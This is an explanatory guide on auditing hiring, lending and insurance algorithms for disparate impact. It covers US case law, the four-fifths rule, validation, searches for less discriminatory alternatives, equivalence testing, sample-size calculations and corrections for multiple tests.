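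The result also depends on how selective the employer is. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81, even though it rejects Black applicants at 2.7 times the rate of White applicants.

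The selection-rate ratio for a score depends on the cutoff. The lender's Rule 3 has a ratio of 1 with the 10.5% cutoff and 0.375 with the 8% cutoff, although the predicted risks are the same in both cases.

Courts therefore usually want a significance test as well. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), nearly all Black and White police officers passed a hair test for drugs, so the ratio of pass rates was close to 1. A federal appeals court still found a disparate impact, because Black officers failed more often and chance could not explain the difference. Some courts also ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 survey in which six federal appeals courts supported asking this and three, including the one that decided *Jones*, opposed it.

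### The Uniform Guidelines

The 0.8 figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies required employers to validate a test, meaning to prove that it was related to the job, only if the test had an adverse impact. Validation was expensive, so employers had a strong reason to stay above 0.8.

The agencies called the four-fifths figure a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has changed who applies. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

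The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines in two steps, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The first would rescind the interpretive parts through a final rule projected to be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The second, which must first go through public comment, would end the duty to keep validation records and data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An auditor should check whether the EEOC has issued a final rule.

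Withdrawing the guidelines would not change Title VII. Claimants could still sue and employers could still plead business necessity, but employers would lose an officially approved way of proving it. Courts may keep using the guidelines' validation principles, since these reflect decades of testing practice and Supreme Court precedent. Employers that discard their validation studies could therefore lose their best evidence.

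### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a similar ratio for automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most selected category. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

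The share of each group that scores above the median can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 90 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool predicts good work, or whether it uses sex or a proxy for it.

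### When a disparity is evidence of reliance

A disparity in selection rates does not establish that a rule relies on a protected attribute. The ratio is 0.375 both for Rule 2 and for Rule 3 with the lower cutoff, so an audit report that gives only selection rates should not describe a rule as "using" race or sex.

A gap in selection rates is evidence of reliance on a protected attribute when the groups would probably have had similar rates without that reliance. Matched résumés meet this condition by design. Real applicants sometimes come close, especially for jobs that most people could learn to do. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a trucking company employed 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom 8 were Black. The Supreme Court accepted this as strong evidence of intentional discrimination, supported by testimony from people the company had turned away.

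For skilled work, an employer's workforce must be compared with people qualified for the job. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about a district that employed few Black teachers, the Supreme Court held that the proper comparison was with qualified teachers in the local labor market, not with the district's pupils. For the same reason, an auditor who finds a gap in approval rates should next compare applicants with similar risk.

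### Selection rates as a design target

Raghavan and Kim raise further objections to using selection rates to build a model. Vendors often test a model for gaps, remove the inputs that contribute to them, rebuild it and repeat until it passes. They may never find out why the gap arose, and a useless model can pass the test. If the fictitious lender approved 1,100 of its 2,000 applicants at random, the ratio of selection rates would be close to 1, but the lender could expect 87 defaults rather than 62 under Rule 2.

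A vendor can also choose test data that makes a tool look fairer. Suppose a screening tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. If the vendor adds 100 well-qualified women who all pass, the women's rate rises to 450 of 1,100, or 41%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, even though the tool hasn't changed. If the law relies on significance tests instead of ratios, a vendor can choose a sample too small to detect the gap.

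Even an honestly conducted audit applies only to the people in its data. A model with equal selection rates in New York may have unequal ones in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. For some tools, it isn't clear who counts as an applicant. When software searches a job site and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so the vendor can compare those ten with everyone on the site or only with people in the same industry.

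One advantage of selection rates over more sophisticated measures is that they require no data on later performance, so a supervisor's unfair ratings can't distort them. Raghavan and Kim would keep them in an audit for this reason, but they would add other measures and would not let a passing result protect the company from later claims.

### Showing that a model serves its purpose

To prove business necessity for a trained model, an employer usually needs a validation study that compares scores with later performance.

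The study is reliable only if its measure of performance is. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill had compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied. The study also covered only experienced White workers, whereas the people taking the test were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not White.

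Raghavan and Kim want developers to report three measures before they put a model into use:

- **Predictive validity.** How accurately the model predicts the outcome, including at the cutoff the company will use.
- **Differential validity.** How that accuracy differs between groups.
- **Subgroup calibration.** Whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group.

Developers can run all three checks at this stage because their training data include everyone's outcomes. But the people in those data may not resemble later applicants, so the company should repeat whatever checks it can once the model is in use.

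Overall accuracy can make a weak justification look stronger. Rule 2's AUC for predicting default is 0.59 across all applicants, but only 0.54 within group 1 and 0.52 within group 2. Guessing would give 0.50. Most of the rule's advantage over guessing comes from distinguishing the groups rather than good and bad risks within each group.

Rule 2 also fails the calibration check because its predictions for district N are too high for group 1 and too low for group 2. The lender can truthfully say that district predicts default, but a court would still have to decide whether such weak predictions within each group justify a 50-point gap in approvals. No general standard sets the required accuracy.

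An employer may have to justify the cutoff as well as the score. Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the cutoff had to measure the minimum needed to do the job successfully, so showing that faster runners made better officers was not enough. The transit agency later produced evidence that satisfied the courts. Other courts have applied easier standards.

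### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even a justified rule can be unlawful if the employer refuses an alternative that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. The fictitious lender has such an alternative if it can learn why group 2 defaults more often. Suppose the cause is irregular income, which affects 5% of group 1 and 35% of group 2 in every district and adds 20 percentage points to the risk of default. These figures produce exactly the true risks in the original example. The lender could detect irregular income from bank statements.

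Under a new Rule 4, the lender predicts risk from district and irregular income and keeps the 10.5% cutoff. Predicted risk is 3% to 5% for applicants with regular incomes and 23% to 25% for the others, so the lender declines only applicants with irregular incomes.

| | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Ratio | Loans | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 100% | 30% | 0.30 | 1,300 | 74 |
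| Rule 2 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 1,100 | 62 |
| Rule 3, 10.5% cutoff | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 2,000 | 158 |
| Rule 4 | 95% | 65% | 0.68 | 1,600 | 61 |

Rule 4 is better than Rule 2 for the lender and for both groups. It still fails the four-fifths rule, but an alternative only has to reduce the disparity. The lender could object to Rule 4 if checking bank statements cost more than the extra loans earned.

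Developers can often find an alternative without collecting new information, because many models can fit the same data about equally well while producing different disparities. Researchers call this model multiplicity. A developer can change the inputs, the outcome the model predicts, the type of model or its settings, and compare the results.

Before the search, the developer should decide how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap in selection rates. It should also test the chosen model on data not used in the search. The model with the smallest gap among 500 trained models probably got there partly by luck, and its advantage may shrink with new applicants.

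### Testing whether both accuracy and disparity can improve

Auerbach and colleagues provide a statistical test for this. Let A be an algorithm's accuracy for a group and D the disparity between groups. A new algorithm improves on the current one by the chosen amounts if

A(new) / A(current) > 1 + Δ, for each group

D(new) / D(current) < 1 − Δ_f

If Δ and Δ_f are zero, any improvement counts. The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm achieves the improvement. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

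1. Split the records at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to build a candidate algorithm.
3. On the second part, test whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity. All three results must be significant.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the median is below half the usual threshold, so 2.5% for a test at the 5% level.

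The repetition guards against an analyst who keeps splitting the data until one split gives the desired answer. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Auerbach and colleagues prove that taking the median over enough splits makes this manipulation less likely to succeed.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the health care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illnesses. The data covered 48,784 patients, and the hospital automatically enrolled those with the top 3% of scores in an extra-care program. They measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year, and disparity by the difference in that number between Black and White patients. Over seven splits of the data, the median p-value was 0.0001, so the hospital could have had a more accurate algorithm with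 a smaller disparity. They found that the disparity could be greatly reduced without losing accuracy, but could not establish that accuracy could be greatly improved without increasing the disparity.

This is strong evidence against a defense that the hospital needed its algorithm to find the sickest patients. It would be weaker evidence if the hospital's goal were to reduce costs, because the candidate algorithms predicted illness and the test scored them on how well they did so. The choice of goal therefore matters as much as the statistics. Failing to reject the null hypothesis also wouldn't prove that no alternative exists, since the analyst may have searched badly or had too little data.

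### Searching without the company's data or computers

Under Title VII the claimant has to prove that an alternative exists, but the employer or its vendor usually has the data, the model and the computing power. Raghavan and Kim note that very few claimants win by proving an alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating what a large model could achieve without training one.

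Their method relies on the trade-off between a model's prediction error and its disparity. For each level of disparity, there is a lowest error that a model can reach, and these points form a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the company's model lies well above the curve, another model could have the same error with a smaller disparity. To estimate the curve, the claimant trains small models with different penalties on disparity, fits a formula to their results and extrapolates to the size of the company's model. As few as seven small models may be enough.

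The claimant would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of the contested model and the amount of data used to train it. That is much less than a copy of the model, so a judge worried about trade secrets may be more willing to order disclosure of this information.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data, where it still worked when some of its assumptions failed. Two features of the theory limit its use in court. It assumes that the protected attribute is unrelated to the other inputs, which is false wherever proxies exist, though the researchers don't expect this to change the curve. It also gives the models access to the attribute, so the curve could indicate an alternative that an employer may not lawfully use. The researchers acknowledge that a court might not accept an estimated curve as proof. It could still help a claimant persuade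 a judge to order access to the model itself.

### Whether the law suits algorithms better than people

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was written for, though many scholars think it suits algorithms poorly. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, an auditor can rerun it under controlled conditions, and it is a single process rather than a manager's mixture of moods, habits and prejudices.

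A common practice can be easier to identify when decisions rely on shared software than when many managers make them separately. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue together over pay and promotion because thousands of managers had made the decisions in their own ways and the women could not identify a common practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge called the software's recommendation system a "unified policy" that could affect applicants nationwide. Alternatives are also easier to test with software, because a developer can retrain a model and measure the difference, which isn't possible with a manager's mind.

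Kim and Eisler think there are few successful cases because claimants lack information. Applicants often don't know that software evaluated them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler would let testers sue after submitting fictitious applications, require companies to report outcomes by group, and give regulators a right to see aggregate results.

Their argument is persuasive for a fixed formula like Rule 2 but weaker for language models, where small changes in the instructions or the order of candidates can change the result, and an employer may use several versions in a year. Someone also has to choose the population to run the model on, and Raghavan and Kim show how much that choice matters. Kim and Eisler add that a company will struggle to justify a model it can't explain, but a good validation study might satisfy a court without an explanation of how the model works internally.

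The proposed reporting requirement also conflicts with current policy, because Kim and Eisler would model it on the EEOC's annual workforce reports, which the commission has proposed to end. More fundamentally, they concede that correcting a disparity may require a developer to take race into account, and that the Supreme Court has become steadily less willing to allow this.

### Using race to repair a model

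*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on this conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 White candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the White pass rate. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters, nearly all of them White, sued because they had lost their chance of promotion.

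The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. As well as results that failed the four-fifths rule, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

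Scholars disagree about how far this permission extends to building a model. Raghavan's coauthor Pauline Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that scholars who defend race-conscious repairs as affirmative action concede too early that the repairs are discrimination and need a special excuse. She would first ask whether a particular repair discriminates at all. Employers lawfully collect data on race and try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Correcting unrepresentative data or choosing a better outcome to predict likewise removes an unfair obstacle without preferring anyone by race.

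She adds that no single correct model exists before a developer considers race. Several models may be equally accurate but select different people, so an applicant who would have succeeded under one of them has no right to have that model used. She accepts that some repairs are probably unlawful and that others, including some that use race when making predictions, are legally uncertain.

Opponents argue that a developer who rejects a model because of its racial results has acted because of race, even if the replacement doesn't use race as an input. The Office of Legal Counsel takes this view of neutral measures meant to change a racial balance. The EEOC goes further and objects to its own workforce reports, whereas Pauline Kim treats collecting such data as routine.

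Her point about baselines is strongest before a company has used any model. Once Rule 2 is in use, the lender can identify who would lose from a change. Rule 4 would refuse 145 people whom Rule 2 approves, 40 of them from group 1. But it would refuse those 145 because their incomes are irregular, and the lender would have good reason to switch even if it had never compared the groups.

The hardest case is a choice between two equally accurate models when the only reason to prefer one is its smaller disparity. Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing such an alternative, so it would be strange if choosing it voluntarily were disparate treatment. An opponent can reply that the Constitution overrides the statute. Justice Scalia predicted in his *Ricci* concurrence that the Court would eventually have to settle the conflict between the two. Kim wrote before the Court's decisions in the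 Harvard case and *Callais*, which make her position riskier to rely on.

A company can reduce the risk by comparing candidate models before it scores real applicants and recording its business reasons for the choice. It should not set a different cutoff for each group, because Title VII has, since 1991, expressly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or cutoffs by race or sex. Rule 3 is easier to defend than such an adjustment, because the lender uses group labels to fit it but gives everyone the same group label when making predictions.

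An employer that openly favors an underrepresented group would need an affirmative-action defense, which has become harder to use. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 affirmative-action guidelines effective July 6, 2026, so employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), still stand, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes.

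## Set the sample size and pass mark, and report the result

An auditor who chooses the controls and the pass mark after seeing the results can often get whichever verdict the client wants. Under the fictitious lender's Rule 2, adding district to the regression reduces a 50-point gap in approvals to zero. The auditor should write down the main choices, date them and give someone else a copy before opening the data.

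### What to fix before seeing the data

- **The question.** Which legal claim the audit addresses, and which test is evidence on it.
- **The population and groups.** Whose applications the audit covers, which groups it compares, and where the group labels come from.
- **The controls.** Which facts the auditor will hold constant, and why each is legitimate.
- **The margin.** The smallest gap that matters.
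- **The decision rule.** The test, the significance level, the formula for the standard error, and the results that count as a pass or a failure.

Huang and Hooker recommend submitting all requests within a short period, so the company is less likely to update its model partway through. They also record the time and model version for each request and keep a digital fingerprint of the data file, which would reveal any later change.

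The margin is usually the hardest choice. Colorado's draft testing rule for life insurers uses a margin of 5 percentage points for approval rates and 5% of the average premium for prices. Huang and Hooker take such figures from regulators but acknowledge that nobody has yet linked them to the cost to customers. A margin makes no sense when testing whether a fixed rule relies directly on a protected attribute, because a single changed decision proves that it does.

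The auditor can still run unplanned analyses but should label them. Vohra and Ravikiran found that their first hiring rankings were too imprecise to be useful, so they collected 12,000 more candidate placements and reported the extension separately from the planned tests.

### How many pairs a paired test needs

In a paired test, only the discordant pairs, where one candidate gets a yes and the other a no, reveal a gap. If p is the share of pairs that are discordant and d is the gap to detect, the number of pairs needed is

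n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two screening tests, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

Suppose 5% of pairs are discordant and the auditor wants to detect a 1-point gap:

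1. The square root of 0.05 is 0.2236, and 1.96 × 0.2236 = 0.438.
2. The square root of 0.05 − 0.0001 is 0.2234, and 0.84 × 0.2234 = 0.188.
3. The sum is 0.626, and its square is 0.392.
4. Dividing by 0.01², or 0.0001, gives about 3,900 pairs.

About 195 of those pairs would be discordant, with roughly 117 favoring one group and 78 the other. Detecting a gap half as large needs roughly four times as many pairs, or 15,700.

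The auditor can only guess the share of discordant pairs before running a pilot. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the share was 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo but ranged from about 2% to 15% among the later models. At 15%, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 11,800 pairs.

The choice of test also affects the required sample size. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the test has less power with a continuity correction, which is the subtraction of 1 in the formula Gao and colleagues use, than without one. Here the correction raises the requirement from 3,900 pairs to about 4,100.

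### Why finding no gap is not a pass

A small audit can easily miss a real gap. Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Colorado's draft rule has the same weakness, because an insurer passes if no group coefficient is statistically significant, however large the estimated gap. An insurer with few customers can therefore pass because it has too little data to show a gap.

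Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The null hypothesis is that the true gap Δ is at least as large as the margin δ in one direction or the other, and the company passes only if the data reject it. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. With Δ̂ as the estimated gap and SE as its standard error, a large sample must satisfy both conditions at the 5% level:

(Δ̂ + δ) / SE > 1.645

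(Δ̂ − δ) / SE < −1.645

The first condition rules out a gap of δ or more against one group, and the second rules out a gap that large against the other. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that meeting both conditions is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval lie between −δ and +δ.

Huang and Hooker use the interval to reach one of three verdicts. The rule passes if the whole interval is inside the margin and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the auditor doesn't have enough information. With a margin of 1 point and 5% of pairs discordant, possible results include:

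| Pairs | Discordant pairs favoring each group | Gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 and 25 | 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 | No | Not enough information |
| 4,000 | 100 and 100 | 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 | No | Pass |
| 4,000 | 120 and 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Not enough information |
| 4,000 | 150 and 50 | 2.5 | 1.9 to 3.1 | Yes | Fail |
| 40,000 | 1,100 and 900 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Pass |

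The third row needs careful wording in a report because the auditor has established that a gap exists but not whether it exceeds the margin. The last row is a pass only because somebody decided in advance that a gap of half a point was tolerable.

Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for rankings at 0.067 positions, the largest gap in an earlier study. Their hiring result is a pass because it rules out a Black–White gap that large. They could rule out only gaps above 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage, so those results are inconclusive. A margin from an earlier study can be used to check whether that study's result holds elsewhere, but an employer can't use it to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

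*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. With similar caution, it labels a claim "underpowered" rather than "false" if the test was too small to support it.

Passing an equivalence test can take more data than detecting a gap. If 5% of pairs are discordant and the margin is 1 percentage point, a model with no gap needs about 4,300 pairs for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true gap of half a percentage point needs about 12,400.

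For prices, Huang and Hooker estimate the variance from a pilot sample and scale it up to find the required number of quotes. Their formula accounts for only one end of the margin, so it underestimates that number when the true gap is near zero. In the paired example it would give 3,100 pairs, and a model with no gap would then pass only about 60% of the time.

### Testing many groups or models

If an auditor tests 14 models that have no gap, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a model's p-value must be below 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036 to count as significant. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Grok-4.1-fast's preference for Black names had a p-value of 0.019, which is significant alone but not after the correction.

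Bonferroni makes real gaps harder to find. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg method on their 36 comparisons, which limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/36, the second with 0.05 × 2/36, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is below its threshold, and report that comparison and every one ranked before it.

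How many tests to correct for depends on the claim. Huang and Hooker don't correct across insurers, because each verdict concerns one company, but they would correct across several suspected proxies within a company. A journalist who tests 34 insurers and writes about the worst one should correct for all 34.

A company that must pass for every group doesn't need a correction for multiple tests to prevent false passes, since too large a gap for any one group is enough to fail it. But even a company with a fair rule will have trouble passing. If it has an 80% chance of passing for each of four groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 41% chance of passing for all four.

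Estimates for small groups, such as older Asian women, are very uncertain when they are based on only a few dozen people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes replacing a single fixed threshold with tests that account for each group's size. An auditor should list groups that are too small to assess and not count them as passes.

### Car insurance prices in Illinois

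Huang and Hooker's study of 34 car insurers applies most of these steps to real prices. It uses quotes for 923 ZIP codes that the news organization ProPublica published in 2017. Every quote was for the same customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average premium was $482 in the 104 ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not White, 35.5% more than the $356 average elsewhere, although the state's measure of insurance losses was only 11.6% higher there.

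A regression on an insurer's prices can have a standard error even though the insurer's formula always returns the same price for the same profile. Suppose the insurer charges $100, $200 and $400 for drivers with no accidents, one accident and two accidents. An auditor who samples only the first two kinds of driver will estimate that an accident adds $100, and one who samples only the last two will estimate $200. The estimate depends on who is in the sample because each auditor fits a straight line to a curve. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) describes this effect for regression in general.

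The ordinary formula for the variance of the coefficients is

σ̂²(XᵀX)⁻¹

X is the table of inputs, and σ̂² is the average squared residual, where a residual is the difference between a quoted price and the price the auditor's equation predicts. The formula treats the residuals as random noise that is equally large for every kind of profile. For a fixed price formula, the residuals are the equation's own errors, and they may be larger in minority ZIP codes. Huang and Hooker therefore use

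(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here xᵢ is the list of inputs for profile i and rᵢ is its residual, so each profile contributes its own error instead of the average. The calculation also uses a refinement called HC3, which enlarges the residuals of unusual profiles. Across the insurers, the corrected standard error ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary one. The correction assumes that the profiles are a random sample. An auditor with quotes for every ZIP code of interest would have no sampling error to estimate.

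For the conditional test, Huang and Hooker compared prices after controlling for the state's loss figures and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. An insurer passed if its 90% interval was within both $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and a price ratio of 0.80 to 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, with gaps of $34 to $158 a year. A test using ordinary standard errors would also have detected these gaps.

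The verdicts depend heavily on the dollar margin. If the ratio were the only test, 17 insurers would have passed, nine would have failed, and eight would have had intervals that crossed the limit. Anyone who cites the study as showing that every insurer failed should also give the margin.

The proxy test checked whether the coefficient on the state's loss figures shifted when the regression included the minority label. Accounting for the overlap between the regressions with and without that label reduced the standard errors by 92% on average. All 34 shifts then became significant, when none had been before, and 16 of them also exceeded the 10% threshold for a flag. For example, the 12.5% shift at Metropolitan Property and Casualty went from 1.3 standard errors to 15.7.

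Those 34 results from the proxy test largely repeat the conditional test, so they are not 34 separate discoveries. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, each shift equals the insurer's conditional gap multiplied by a number that measures how closely losses track minority ZIP codes. That number is about 0.09 for every insurer because they all quoted for the same ZIP codes.

The standard error formula for the corrected shift also needs checking. It uses prices where the conditional test uses residuals, so it would give a nonzero standard error even if the auditor's equation fit the pricing formula exactly and the coefficients were therefore identical in every sample. An auditor could check the standard error by repeatedly drawing new random samples of the ZIP codes and refitting both regressions.

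Huang and Hooker acknowledge several limits:

- The data describe ZIP codes, not customers, and the minority label comes from the census makeup of each ZIP code, not from anyone's recorded race.
- The loss figures cover 2012 to 2014 and combine all insurers. An insurance trade group objected that they don't represent each company's own risks.
- Other legitimate factors, such as an insurer's territories, might explain part of the gap.
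- The quotes are for one kind of driver and are not premiums that customers paid.

The auditors also chose the loss figures as a control themselves, and the study doesn't establish that any insurer used them to set prices. A flag is therefore a good reason to request an insurer's pricing inputs and claims records, but it doesn't prove that the insurer used a proxy for race.

### Statistical error and the burden of proof

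Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that the company complies with the law. The auditor has to prove otherwise, so the company benefits from releasing as little data as possible. An equivalence test starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the company doesn't comply, so the company benefits from releasing more.

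New York City's rules for hiring tools require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, and the tool is in fact fair, more data will not produce a significant result except by chance.

The choice of test should depend on which law applies. New York's insurance regulator expects insurers to show that outside data don't serve as an unlawful proxy, so an equivalence test is suitable. Under Title VII the claimant has to prove a disparity, and an employer's failure to pass an equivalence test doesn't prove one.

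When auditors use a 5% significance level, more than 5% of their significant findings can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hiring tools have a real gap, and an auditor tests them all at that level with 80% power. The auditor will find 80 of the real gaps and also raise about 45 false alarms among the other 900 tools, so 36% of the significant findings will be wrong. Kaye and Stern reject some commentators' proposal to balance the rates of false alarms and missed gaps to match the civil standard of "more probable than not", because neither rate is the probability that a claim is true.

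In two 1977 cases, the Supreme Court wrote that social scientists become suspicious when a result from a large sample is more than "two or three standard deviations" from what chance would predict. Those distances correspond to p-values of about 5% and 0.3%. Many courts also consider the size of the gap. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), the company had hired only about 50 fewer older workers than expected, out of nearly 7,300. The p-value was 1 in 50,000, but a federal appeals court held that this evidence was not enough to get to trial.

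Ruling out chance doesn't prove discrimination either. In *Coleman v. Quaker Oats* (2000), the p-value was 3 in 100 billion, but the disparity disappeared after the analysis included other relevant variables.

US courts generally admit standard statistical methods, and the parties then argue about how much weight the results deserve. A judge can still exclude a study that the expert carried out badly or that doesn't fit the question in dispute. Courts also give experts some freedom to choose a method. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), an appeals court held that an expert who found disparities in three of five overlapping age groups did not have to use a particular correction for multiple tests.

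Kaye and Stern suggest asking experts which other analyses they tried and what those showed. An auditor with a dated plan can answer these questions easily. Kaye and Stern add that a court could require the parties to specify their analyses before collecting data.

### A model statement of findings

Vohra and Ravikiran write that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests". A report on the lender's three rules could apply that principle as follows, with invented dates and version numbers:

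**Scope.** The auditor tested versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 of the lender's approval rule on March 2, 2026, through the lender's batch-scoring interface. Each version had a cutoff of 10.5% predicted risk. The test population was all 2,000 applications from 2025, half from each group, with self-reported group labels. The auditor also used default records for 2,000 earlier loans with the same mix of groups and districts. The findings do not cover other versions, cutoffs or populations.

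Version 1.0 of Rule 1 relies directly on group. Changing only the group label changed the predicted risk for all 2,000 applicants and the decision for 900. The rule approved 100% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. The auditor did not investigate why the lender included group or whether a legal exception permits its use.

**Rule 2, version 2.0** has no group field, so the attribute-change test does not apply. The rule approved 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. In the default records, adding group to the regression lowered the weight on district N by 3.03 points, from 5.03 to 2 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.4). The auditor concludes that the rule relies on district partly as a proxy for group. The size of the proxy part depends on which causes of default the lender records. The auditor found no evidence on whether anyone chose the district for this reason, because the audit did not include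 e-mails or design notes.

**Rule 3, version 3.0.** The rule has no group field, so the attribute-change test does not apply. The rule approved every applicant, and this result has no sampling error because the rule can predict only 7% or 9%. It gives district N a weight of 2 points, the same as in the regression that includes group, so the auditor found no proxy part. The 95% confidence interval for the district's own effect is −0.8 to 4.8 points, so these records are not enough to establish that the district affects default. With a cutoff of 8%, this version would approve 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.
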